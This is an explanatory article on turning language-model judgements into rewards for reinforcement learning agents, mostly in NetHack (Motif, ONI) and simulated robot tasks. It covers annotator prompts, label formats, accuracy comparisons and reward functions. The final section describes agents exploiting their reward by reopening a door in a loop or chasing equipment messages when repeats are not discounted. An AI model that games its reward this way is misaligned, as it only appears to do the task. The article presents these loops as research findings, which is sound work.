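# Using Language-Model Labels as Rewards for Training Agents at Scale

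## Rewards, sparse feedback and the idea of asking a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a person usually has to write the rule that produces it. In a game, the rule may just copy the score. For many other tasks, nobody has a good rule, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) identified this as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real-world problems in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. One response is to take the reward from a language model. The model receives a short description of what the agent has just seen or done and labels it, for example as helpful or unhelpful. A program then turns the label into a number.

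### How an agent learns from rewards

At each step $t$ the environment gives the agent an observation $o_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment answers with a new observation $o_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_{t+1}$. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written $\pi$, which assigns a probability to every available action given what the agent has observed. One complete attempt at the task, from first observation to last, is a trajectory. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

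$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1.

Most current policies are neural networks, and a common way to train them is the policy gradient. The agent plays for a while with its present policy. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$:

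$$g \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

This is an average over the $N$ steps in a batch of play. Inside the sum, the first factor is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely. The second, the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, fixes the sign and size of that change. To estimate it, the algorithm trains a value function $V$, which predicts the return from a given observation onwards. For a stretch of play that ends at step $T$, a simple estimate is

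$$\hat{A}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_T + \gamma^{T-t} V(o_T) - V(o_t)$$

This quantity is the reward the agent received, plus the reward it can expect from where it ended up, minus the reward it could expect at the start. Rewards affect the policy only through this quantity.

Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy. PPO uses each batch of experience for several rounds of updates, which often wreck the policy if nothing limits them. It therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one and removes any gain from pushing their ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this clipping as a way to approximate, with less computation, older methods that enforced a limit. Schulman and colleagues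 tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the band at 0.8 to 1.2 and −0.39 with no limit. PPO also usually includes an entropy bonus, a small term that rewards keeping the policy random enough to try new things.

### What happens when the reward is rare

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in the dungeon game NetHack. The task's only reward is 50 points for finding a character called the Oracle, who in this version lives in one particular branch of the dungeon, below the fifth level. A new agent moves more or less at random. It bumps into walls, starves or is killed by a jackal, and its reward at every step is zero.

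With these zero rewards, the value function soon learns to predict a return of zero everywhere, which is accurate for this agent. Every term in $\hat{A}_t$ is then zero, and so is the gradient. An attempt that reached the fourth level and one that ended beside the starting square both produce no update. Only the entropy bonus still acts, and it pushes the policy towards randomness. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, make the general point that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is easy to write and describes the goal accurately, but gives no gradient almost everywhere.

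A lucky success is of limited help in training. The 50 points arrive at a single step after thousands of actions, and the algorithm has to spread the credit among them, though most had nothing to do with the result. Discounting also shrinks the signal, so with $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward is worth about a third of a point for an action taken 5,000 steps before the agent reaches the Oracle.

In experiments on NetHack, agents have struggled to learn when rewards are rare. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a billion steps with four different starting characters. Apart from one lucky episode, none found the Oracle. When the goal was the staircase down to the next level, the same kind of agent succeeded in 50% to 80% of attempts, depending on the character. Some randomly generated levels put that staircase close to the start, so even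 a weak agent sometimes reaches it and gets a reward to learn from. Zheng and colleagues later trained an agent with PPO for two billion steps on the game's own rewards. It did reasonably well when the reward was the running score, but failed completely on the Oracle task and on two tasks that give a reward only for reaching the staircase on the third or fourth level.

### Adding a second reward

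The reward that the environment gives for the task is the extrinsic reward. A designer can add another, the intrinsic reward, whose purpose is to guide learning along the way. The agent then trains on the sum

$$\bar{r}(o) = r(o) + \beta \cdot r_{\text{int}}(o)$$

where $r(o)$ is the extrinsic reward for an observation, $r_{\text{int}}(o)$ the intrinsic one, and $\beta$ a weight. Zheng and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5. With two of their three kinds of intrinsic reward, a larger weight worked better when the game's own reward was rare and a smaller one when it was frequent.

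In the Oracle example, an intrinsic reward might give the agent a small bonus for opening a hidden passage, killing a monster or going down a level. The advantages are then no longer all zero. The agent gets better at staying alive and moving deeper, which makes it more likely to earn the 50 points.

Writing $r_{\text{int}}$ is difficult. A traditional choice is the distance to the goal, but NetHack places the Oracle at random, so the designer would have to read its position from the game's internal state. Rewarding depth is easier to program, but it can lead an agent to rush downwards and meet monsters it is too weak to fight. Klissarov and colleagues saw this greedy descent in agents trained on the score alone.

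Later in the game, the player needs very detailed knowledge. Küttler and colleagues give the example of crossing to Medusa's island. Water ruins scrolls and spellbooks unless the hero carries them in a greased bag. Greased armour stops a kraken from dragging the hero under, but a cursed can of grease makes the hero drop the weapon instead. On arrival, the hero needs either a towel to use as a blindfold or a mirror. An expert could write rewards for all this, but would have to start again for a different task, such as collecting gold.

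Novelty rewards do not require an expert. Random network distillation, for instance, rewards the agent for observations on which a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network. The prediction error is large in places the agent has rarely visited. Küttler and colleagues found that this method raised success on the staircase task by about 14 percentage points for one character and lowered it by 13 for another. It did not solve the Oracle task. NetHack constantly produces new situations, most of which are useless to the player.

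### NetHack as a testbed

Much of the research on language-model rewards uses the game NetHack. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet and get out again. The game generates new levels each time, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The agent has 93 actions to choose from, including eating, kicking and praying, and the game contains over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster. Winning takes an expert tens of thousands of turns and can take hundreds of thousands. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, attributes the poor results of agents that learn NetHack from scratch to sparse reward, difficult credit assignment, very long games and a large element of chance.

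The agent also sees only part of the game. It observes a map of symbols with 21 rows and 79 columns, the hero's statistics, the inventory and sometimes a line of text. It cannot see what is in unexplored rooms.

That line of text makes NetHack convenient here. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the game shows a message on about 10% to 20% of screens, usually to report an event, such as "You kill the goblin!" or "That door is closed." The message serves as a caption, a short text that describes the observation, and a language model can judge it without seeing the map. On the remaining screens the caption is empty. Environments that print no messages would need a separate captioning model, and its mistakes would add to those of the language model.

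### From human judgements to language-model judgements

Researchers learned rewards from human judgements before they used language models to supply the judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict their answers, and the agent trained on the network's output. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so asking a person about every step was impractical, but people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. It is unclear how one would write a reward for a backflip by hand, but a simulated robot learned to do one with about an hour of this feedback.

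Five years later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the human judges with a language model to train a harmless chat assistant. The assistant wrote two replies to a prompt designed to provoke harmful answers, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle from a short written list. A reward model trained on these choices then supplied the reward. Humans still provided the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues called the method "RL from AI Feedback", often shortened to RLAIF.

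It was unclear whether such labels were as good as human ones until Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-feedback model to those of an untreated baseline 71% of the time, and summaries from the human-feedback model 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model score each reply from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well as using one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, also reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation, but warns that bias or overconfidence in the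 AI judge can distort what the trained model learns.

Language models are best at handling single pieces of text, such as chat replies. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model's judgements to reward small game-playing agents. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's goal or a few examples of it, and the outcome of a game, and asked whether the outcome fitted the goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In a bargaining game where the agent accepts or rejects one offer, GPT-3 labelled 91% of outcomes correctly, and the trained agents acted as the user wanted 90% of the time. In a longer negotiation over books, hats and balls, the agents did so 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

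Training was short, at 10,000 steps for the bargaining agent and 500 for agents in a set of two-player matrix games. Even so, because Kwon and colleagues had limited access to GPT-3, they collected its answers for both tasks in batches beforehand and reused them.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did the same for a simulated robot arm. A program wrote out the positions of the gripper and the objects, and a language model with 13 billion parameters labelled the latest motion good or bad. The agent received +1 or −1 accordingly, in addition to the environment's reward. After at most 200,000 training steps, the agent pushed the right buttons in 70.3% of trials, compared with 41.6% without the language model, and took an umbrella out of its stand in 68.7%, compared with 26.1%. To save time,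 Chu and colleagues queried the model only at every fourth step in their experiments, although Zheng and colleagues describe the method as labelling every step.

The gains are large, but they were measured on two tasks with three runs of each. The comparison agent had no intrinsic reward, so a simple reward for moving the gripper closer to the object might have worked as well. The descriptions also relied on exact coordinates from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

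### Judging and acting

All of this work depends on a premise stated by Klissarov and colleagues, that evaluating is often easier than generating. Their example is a locked door. An agent that starts from nothing has no reason to value the first key it finds and must discover by trial and error that keys open doors. People have written this down many times, so a language model trained on their text can label finding a key as good. The model needs only the caption to do this, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose actions. To open the door itself, the model would have to interpret the map, keep track of where it had been and choose among dozens of commands at every step.

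In an earlier essay, *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) made the related argument that a successful AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly. His claim leaves open whether judging work is easier than doing it.

The premise is a rule of thumb that can fail. In the matrix games of Kwon and colleagues, GPT-3 had to identify which outcomes were, for example, fair or efficient, and its answers were free of error only 61% of the time. The agents trained on these labels still did better, at 88%, because each had to find only one acceptable outcome. A language model's judgement is likely to be most reliable when the value of an event is common knowledge and the caption describes the event plainly, as many of NetHack's messages do.

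Kwon and Chu could query a language model directly because their agents learned from comparatively little experience. An agent in NetHack may train for billions of steps, and a language model is too slow and expensive to label more than a tiny share of them.

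## What the language model is asked, and how well it answers

For each of the few observations that get a label, a program writes a prompt, a language model called the annotator answers it, and the program extracts a verdict from the answer. The wording of the prompt, the form of the answer and the choice of model all affect the label, and therefore the reward.

### From screen to label

Suppose an agent in NetHack searches the end of a corridor and the game prints "You find a hidden passage." In ONI, Zheng and colleagues' system, a program copies this message into a prompt and sends it to the annotator. The prompt includes nothing else from the agent's game, such as the hero's health or the previous message.

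The rest of the prompt is the same for every caption. One sentence gives the goal of maximising the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The two possible labels are FOO for "extremely helpful" messages and BAR for all others, including neutral and lukewarm ones. Zheng and colleagues add that a message is helpful if it reflects progress in the game, not if it gives the player useful information. Without this warning, an annotator might label "That door is closed." FOO because it informs the player.

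That message is one of four examples in the prompt and is labeled BAR. The other three, labeled FOO, are killing a goblin and gaining a level, picking up five gold pieces, and hearing someone count money. The last FOO label is generous, since the agent has only heard a sign of gold nearby.

The annotator must answer in three parts: what it knows about NetHack, a one-sentence analysis of the message, and the label. A language model writes from left to right, so the label can draw on the analysis before it. Asking for reasoning before the answer is called chain-of-thought prompting. For the hidden passage, a good analysis would note that the passage may open up the rest of the level, and the label would be FOO. The program stores FOO as 1 and BAR as 0. ONI labels each caption only once, so a mistake on a common message lasts for the whole training run.

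In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues showed the annotator pairs of captions and asked which was more likely to lead to progress. They told it to act as a "helpful and honest judge" of play, and found that this wording helped it stick to the captions instead of inventing events. The annotator wrote down background on NetHack, analysed and compared the captions, and then answered 1, 2 or None.

The annotator, Llama 2 70B, compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." and chose the first. Its explanation was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet could help in combat. The point about the helmet is sound, but a staircase up leads back towards the surface. In another pair, the annotator compared an empty caption with "It's solid stone." and sensibly declined to choose, but its explanation misread the message as describing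 the floor under the hero. The game prints that message when the hero bumps into a wall. Neither error affected the label, because only the verdict goes into the training data.

Motif's program finds the verdict by searching the answer for the words "best description" followed by 1, 2 or none, allowing for differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. If nothing matches, it prompts the model again in the same conversation for an answer in the required format. If that fails too, it drops the pair. Klissarov and colleagues got a verdict about 90% of the time with most of their prompts. When the two captions are identical, as they were in roughly 5% to 10% of pairs, the program records "no preference" without querying the model.

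Small models do not always follow a required answer format. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used two small models to label images of robot tasks. For each model, they chose the smallest version that reliably ended its answer with the required phrase.

### What each kind of label can express

The simplest label marks a single observation as helpful or unhelpful. It doesn't measure how helpful the observation is, so finding a few gold pieces earns the same reward as finding a rare artefact, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

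A preference label ranks two observations. Each answer is only one of three options, but over many pairs the better events are chosen more often, so a reward model trained on the results can give them higher rewards. A preference does not show whether either observation is good in itself, since one of two bad events can still be chosen. Klissarov and colleagues also let the language model decline to choose when a pair has no clear winner, to reduce mistaken labels.

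An annotator can rate a single observation with a number, say from 0 to 5. This format seems simple and able to express degree, but it works only if a 3 means the same thing from one query to the next. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings with preferences on web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. The agents' only reward came from the annotator. Ratings did nearly as well as preferences on the web tasks, where episodes are short, but much worse on NetHack. Preferences were the only format that worked in all four settings.

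However, the ratings were used directly as rewards, while the preferences were first used to train a reward model, which can average out some of the annotator's mistakes. Part of the gap may therefore come from this extra step rather than from the format.

An annotator can also rank several observations at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna three to five images of a simulated robot arm and asked it to order them by progress on the task. Their program discarded any answer that was not a valid ranking. A ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons, so four such queries yield 40 comparisons, while four pairwise queries yield four.

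The extra comparisons from ranking brought no clear benefit. With the best ranking size for each task, the trained arm opened a drawer in 86% of attempts, closed a door in 54% and pressed a button in 41%. With single pairs, it succeeded in 89%, 39% and 38%. Katkuri and colleagues trained only five agents per method, and results on the door and the button varied so much between agents that these differences could easily be chance. The comparisons within one ranking also overlap heavily, so ten of them hold less information than ten separate pairs.

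### Whether a larger annotator is better

Before choosing an annotator for Motif, Klissarov and colleagues asked two models about NetHack. Llama 2 70B accurately described the game and its goal, while FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, described it as a first-person shooter. In a later comparison, agents trained with labels from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached the third dungeon level more often than agents trained with labels from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

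Zheng and colleagues later ran Motif again with the newer Llama 3.1. They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on two tasks, maximising the score and finding the Oracle, with five runs of each. They found no significant difference and used the smaller model from then on.

These results are compatible. A newer small model may be capable enough to sort the messages from early in the game, most of which report simple events such as killing a newt or opening a door. But the two experiments used different tasks as well as different models, so they do not show that the newer model generation explains the change. Size might still matter for Llama 3.1 on the task of reaching the third level.

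Both experiments measured how well the agents played, not how many labels were correct. Two annotators could differ in accuracy and still produce equally good agents, and five runs may be too few to detect a modest difference in performance. The agents rarely got far into the dungeon, so the experiments barely tested labels for messages from later in the game, where judging an event takes more specialised knowledge. The results suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model was good enough for these two tasks, but they do not show that model size is unimportant in general.

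The quality of the annotator's answers also depends on its prior knowledge of the particular game. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word, and colours show which letters are right. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) programmed a nearly optimal player and estimated how good each position was for it. Rewards learned from the language model's preferences matched these estimates almost perfectly. When they changed the meaning of the colours, the model's feedback matched the true value of positions very poorly. The altered game was no harder in principle, but its rules had not appeared in the model's training.

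### Steering the agent through the prompt

A designer can change what the agent learns by changing the goal sentence in the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues first removed that sentence. The remaining prompt, which they call zero-knowledge, named NetHack and asked the annotator to state the goal of the game, but gave no hint that gold, monsters or stairs mattered. An agent trained only on the resulting intrinsic reward still scored well. Putting the sentence back improved the score significantly, so the annotator could infer much of what counts as good play without the sentence, but including it still helped.

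Klissarov and colleagues then wrote three other goal sentences. One favoured collecting gold, one going down the stairs and one fighting, and each told the annotator not to favour other ways of making progress. They trained an agent with each and compared it with an agent from the zero-knowledge prompt:

| Goal in the prompt | Change in the matching behaviour | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
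| Go down the stairs | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fight monsters | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

All three intervals lie above zero, so the prompts steered the agents, though the effect on descents was small. This may be because a prompt changes which behavior earns a reward without making that behavior easier. An agent can find more newts to kill on the first level, but it has to survive the deeper levels to keep descending.

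The new prompts also changed the rewards for other events. With the gold prompt, the message "In what direction?" rose sharply in the ranking. The game prints it when the player is about to act on something such as a door, and Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the annotator associated it with finding gold on the other side. The fighting prompt didn't specify what to fight, and the message "Really attack the little dog?" rose too. The little dog is the hero's pet, and under the default prompt, messages about hurting pets had some of the lowest rewards.

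Zheng and colleagues tested steering in ONI with two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. Each agent concentrated on its own goal. They also tried a simpler reward, which measured how similar the caption's words were to the goal's. It produced two nearly identical agents, because both goals mention gold and monsters and word similarity did not distinguish what the agent should pursue from what it should avoid. In ONI's prompts, however, they changed the labels of the examples as well as the goal. For instance, the label for killing a goblin became BAR in the gold version. The experiment therefore does not show how well the goal sentence would have worked alone.

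### How accurately annotators judge images

If an environment prints no messages, the annotator can be a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Its labels are easier to check than those for NetHack messages, because researchers can read from a simulator exactly how far a drawer is open or how close a ball is to the goal.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested several models on ten tasks, including balancing a pole, moving a robot arm and catching animals in Minecraft. For each task, they collected 100 pairs of images and asked the models which image better achieved the goal. The second image was an improvement in 50 pairs and worse or no different in the other 50. They counted "unsure" as "no improvement", so a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%.

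| Annotator | Average over ten tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 70% (moving a glass of water) | 91% (balancing a pole) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 68% | 60% (pushing a football into a goal) | 81% (straightening a rope, sweeping a cube into a hole) |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 67% | 52% (football) | 90% (milking a cow, shearing a sheep) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 63% | 53% (pole) | 79% (sweeping) |
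| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63% | 50% (pole) | 76% (rope) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | 59% | 50% (five tasks) | 85% (fighting a spider) |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 53% | 32% (pole) | 69% (hunting a cow) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 50% (seven tasks) | 54% (sheep) |

Gemini was the only model that stayed well above chance on every task. The others did well on some tasks and were near chance on others, in a pattern that is hard to predict. Phi-3.5, with about four billion parameters, beat Gemini on two of the Minecraft tasks but was near chance on three other tasks in the table. Gemma, with three times as many parameters, scored exactly 50% on seven tasks, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way for a score of 80% and ten for a score near 50%, so small differences in the table mean little. These models all date from 2025 or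 earlier, and current ones may well do better.

The wording of the question mattered nearly as much as the model. When Chen and colleagues asked for a description of each image before the verdict, GPT-4.1 nano's score rose from 50% to 81% on the sweeping task, but Gemini's fell from 82% to 62% on the spider task. Phi-3.5 scored 90% on milking a cow when asked for a yes or no, and 58% when asked to choose between the two images or answer "unsure".

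The figures in the table come from different wordings of the question. With the single wording that Chen and colleagues used to train agents, Gemini scored 58% on the glass of water and 73% on football, compared with 70% and 87% in the table. Choosing a wording on the same 100 pairs used to measure accuracy also makes accuracy look somewhat higher than it would be on new pairs.

Chen and colleagues then trained agents using two reward models learned from Gemini's preference labels. One scores a single image, and the other compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. The comparison helps when no single image is closest to the goal, as when an agent has to keep running clockwise around a ring. On four Minecraft tasks, their agents succeeded in 52% to 95% of attempts. Agents trained with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that used the same annotator but scored only single images, succeeded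 in 29% to 53%. These figures are rough and probably too high, because they come from three runs of five attempts each, measured at the best point in training.

Both methods reached 100% on the six simpler tasks, including the glass of water, where Gemini's labels were right only 58% of the time in the accuracy test. An agent can apparently learn an easy task from labels that are not much better than guesses, although the test pairs may have been harder than the training pairs.

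Müller and Kudenko ran a larger accuracy test. They took 100 images from successful attempts at each of seven robot tasks and had a model compare every image with every other in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task. The simulator supplied the correct answer, based first on the distance between the object and its target. On four tasks with a robot arm at a table, Ovis2 16B was right 59%, 55%, 48% and 49% of the time. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, Qwen3-VL 8B was right 75%, 70% and 60% of the time. Always choosing the image in the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

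Ovis2 chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. Since every pair appeared in both orders, a model with no position bias would have chosen the second image about half the time. Müller and Kudenko put images in random order during training, so the bias adds noise without favouring any particular image, but it still wastes most of the labels. The option to decline helped little, because Ovis2 used it in at most 1% of comparisons, even on the two tasks where its choices were no better than chance.

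One of those two tasks was opening a drawer, on which Gemini scored 84% in the test by Chen and colleagues. The model explains only part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues had also moved the camera to centre the object and used different image pairs. Katkuri and colleagues also found that the view matters. They had to try several camera positions and made the robot transparent so that it would not hide the object. Even so, the models they tested had trouble with scenes in which the arm had to grasp something. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-VL 8B as the annotator, none of their agents learned to reach a target.

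When an annotator is weak because the images are unfamiliar, a little extra training can help. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues used PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, to label images of the sweeping task, and agents trained on those labels succeeded only 15% of the time. They then trained PaliGemma to describe images of the task, using captions written by the larger GPT-4o. About 100 images were enough to improve the agents substantially, even though the new training data contained no preference labels.

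## Turning labels into a reward function

The agent needs a reward at every step, but the annotator labels only a small share of what the agent observes, so a reward function has to cover the rest. In ONI, Zheng and colleagues built this function in three ways: by looking up stored labels (retrieval), by training a network to predict labels (classification), and by fitting a score to preference labels (ranking).

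### Retrieval

The input to retrieval is a set of captions, each with the label 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful. A program stores them in a hash table, a data structure that finds an entry quickly from its exact text. When the agent receives an observation $o_t$ with caption $c_t$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the table holds } c_t \text{ with the label 1} \\ 0 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

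Suppose the table labels "You find a hidden passage." as 1 and "That door is closed." as 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the first message and 0 for the second. It also receives 0 for "You find a hidden door." until the annotator labels that message. The reward is always 0 or 1, and a 0 can mean either that the annotator judged the event unhelpful or that it hasn't labelled the message yet.

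Retrieval has no network to train and no settings to tune, but it matches only exact text. A label for "You kill the newt!" has no effect on "You kill the gecko!", and "You kill the gecko! Welcome to experience level 3." needs a third label. This matters little early in NetHack because the same few messages recur. It would matter more in an environment where a separate model writes the captions, since that model may describe the same event differently each time.

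### Classification

Classification uses the same labels to train a network $r_\phi$, whose weights are $\phi$. The network estimates the probability that the annotator would call an observation helpful. A threshold $\eta$ then turns the estimate into a reward:

$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi(o_t) > \eta]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. ONI sets $\eta$ to 0.5. Its network reads only the caption, character by character, so captions with similar spelling tend to get similar estimates. If the network has learned that killing newts and jackals is helpful, it may give "You kill the gecko!" an estimate of 0.9. The agent then receives a reward of 1, even though the annotator never labeled that message.

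The network can also generalise too far. It might give "You kick the kitten." a similar reward to "You kick the jackal." because the messages differ by only one word, but the kitten is often the player's own pet.

Like retrieval, classification gives the same reward for every helpful event. The unrounded probability would not fix this, because it measures the network's confidence in the label, not how helpful the event is. Zheng and colleagues tried the raw probability as a reward, along with other values of $\eta$, and the agents performed about equally well with each on all four tasks. The network's outputs had moved close to 0 or 1 during training. They attribute this to the labelling, since each caption has a single label and the network is never trained on conflicting labels for the same text.

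### Ranking

Ranking starts from pairs of observations and a preference label for each pair. The network gives every observation a score $r_\phi(o)$, which can be any number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers the first observation:

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(o_1) - r_\phi(o_2))}}$$

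Say the network currently gives "You descend the stairs." a score of 1.2 and "It's solid stone." a score of −0.3. Then $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{-0.3}$ about 0.74, so the probability is 3.32 divided by 4.06, or about 0.82.

Training adjusts the network to make the annotator's actual verdicts more probable. It does so by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$L = -\left[w_1 \log P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) + w_2 \log P_\phi(o_2 \succ o_1)\right]$$

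The weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ if the annotator chose the first observation, and the reverse if it chose the second. If it declined to choose, each weight is one half. For the stairs and the stone, the three possible verdicts have these effects:

| Annotator's verdict | Loss | Push on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.20 | +0.18 (slightly wider) |
| Stone | 1.70 | −0.82 (much narrower) |
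| No preference | 0.95 | −0.32 (narrower) |

The update to the scores is proportional to $w_1$ minus the predicted probability, so labels that contradict the network's prediction change the scores most. When the language model declines to choose, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of one half, so training pulls the two scores together. Motif and ONI both use this rule. Müller and Kudenko instead leave such pairs out of training, so their network is never trained to score two images equally.

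The output is a graded reward. In Motif, some of the highest scores went to "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs." and "You find a hidden door." But the gap between two scores reflects how consistently the annotator chooses one observation over the other, not how much better that observation is. A gap of 1.5 fits an annotator that picks the higher-scoring one about 82% of the time, and a gap of 2.9 fits 95%. If an annotator always chose six gold pieces over five, the loss for that pair would keep falling as the gap grew, even though one extra gold piece is a trivial difference.

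Fitting one score to many comparisons can correct some of the annotator's mistakes. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) measured this in small grid mazes where the correct order of two states is known. In a maze without locked doors, the language model Mixtral ordered 76% of pairs correctly, and the network trained on its labels ordered 89% correctly. With one locked door, the figures were 65% and 74%. But the labels must be clearly better than chance for this to work. In the one-door maze, Llama-3 8B ordered 54% of pairs correctly, and the network trained on its labels ordered 55% correctly.

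How the pairs are drawn also matters. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates from the list of captions before drawing pairs, the agent failed to learn. The blank caption is by far the most common one during play, but it appeared in very few pairs because the list held about 70,000 different captions. They suspect that this made its score unreliable. An error in that score would affect the reward on most steps. When they kept the duplicates, common captions appeared in more pairs and the agent learned, though ranking still brought no clear gain over classification in ONI's experiments.

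### Normalising the scores and cutting off the low ones

Scores from the ranking model need more processing before an agent can train on them. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. But the agent adds up its rewards over time. If every score were positive, it would gain by staying alive and doing nothing, and if every score were negative, it would gain by dying quickly.

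Motif therefore subtracts the mean score $\mu$ of its dataset and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the scores spread. It then replaces every normalised score below a threshold $\epsilon$ with zero:

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r_\phi(o) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{int}}(o) = \mathbb{1}[\tilde{r}(o) \ge \epsilon]\cdot \tilde{r}(o)$$

If the mean were 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.8, normalization would change the score for the stairs from 1.2 to 1.0 and the score for the stone from −0.3 to about −0.88. Motif sets the threshold at the median, so the lower half of the scores becomes zero. The reward would then be 1.0 for the stairs and zero for the stone.

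ONI has no fixed dataset because its labels arrive while the agent trains. Its ranking version keeps a running mean and standard deviation over the agent's experience and sets the threshold at the mean. The retrieval and classification versions don't need these statistics or a threshold, since their rewards are already 0 or 1.

Klissarov and colleagues use the threshold to reduce noise from the annotator's mistakes, and acknowledge that it also discards information. Kicking the kitten and collapsing under a heavy load were among Motif's lowest-scoring events. The threshold sets the reward for both to zero, the same as for any dull message, so the intrinsic reward is never negative. It can discourage bad behaviour only by rewarding something else more. In their tests on the score task, the exact threshold made little difference.

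### Dividing by the episodic count

A last adjustment reduces the reward for events that repeat. Motif and ONI divide the reward by a power of $N(c_t)$, the number of times the caption has appeared so far in the current episode:

$$r_{\text{normalised}}(o_t) = \frac{r_{\text{int}}(o_t)}{N(c_t)^z}$$

Both systems use $z = 3$. An event with a reward of 1 gives the full reward the first time it occurs, 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. Even if the event repeated forever, the total would be about 1.2. The count resets at the start of each episode.

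Without this division, the reward depends only on the current observation, so the agent receives the full reward each time it repeats an event. An agent that has learned to open a door for a reward of 1 could keep closing and reopening it, receiving 1 every two steps at almost no risk. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$, its return would be about 500. Exploring the next level would bring a few new rewards, but the hero might die there and receive nothing more. Reinforcement learning makes actions with higher returns more likely, so the agent would learn to open and close the door more often.

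Klissarov and colleagues saw such loops when they removed the count from Motif. The annotator reasonably favoured messages about armour and weapons, since good equipment helps the hero. But the agents kept going after these objects even though the version of the game in the score task had no actions for using them.

Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on their baseline, which rewards word similarity to the goal. The baseline performed nearly as well as Motif and ONI with the count, but its success rate fell to zero on all three tasks they tested when the count was removed. This is probably because a similarity score gives some reward to many captions, including ones the agent can produce at will.

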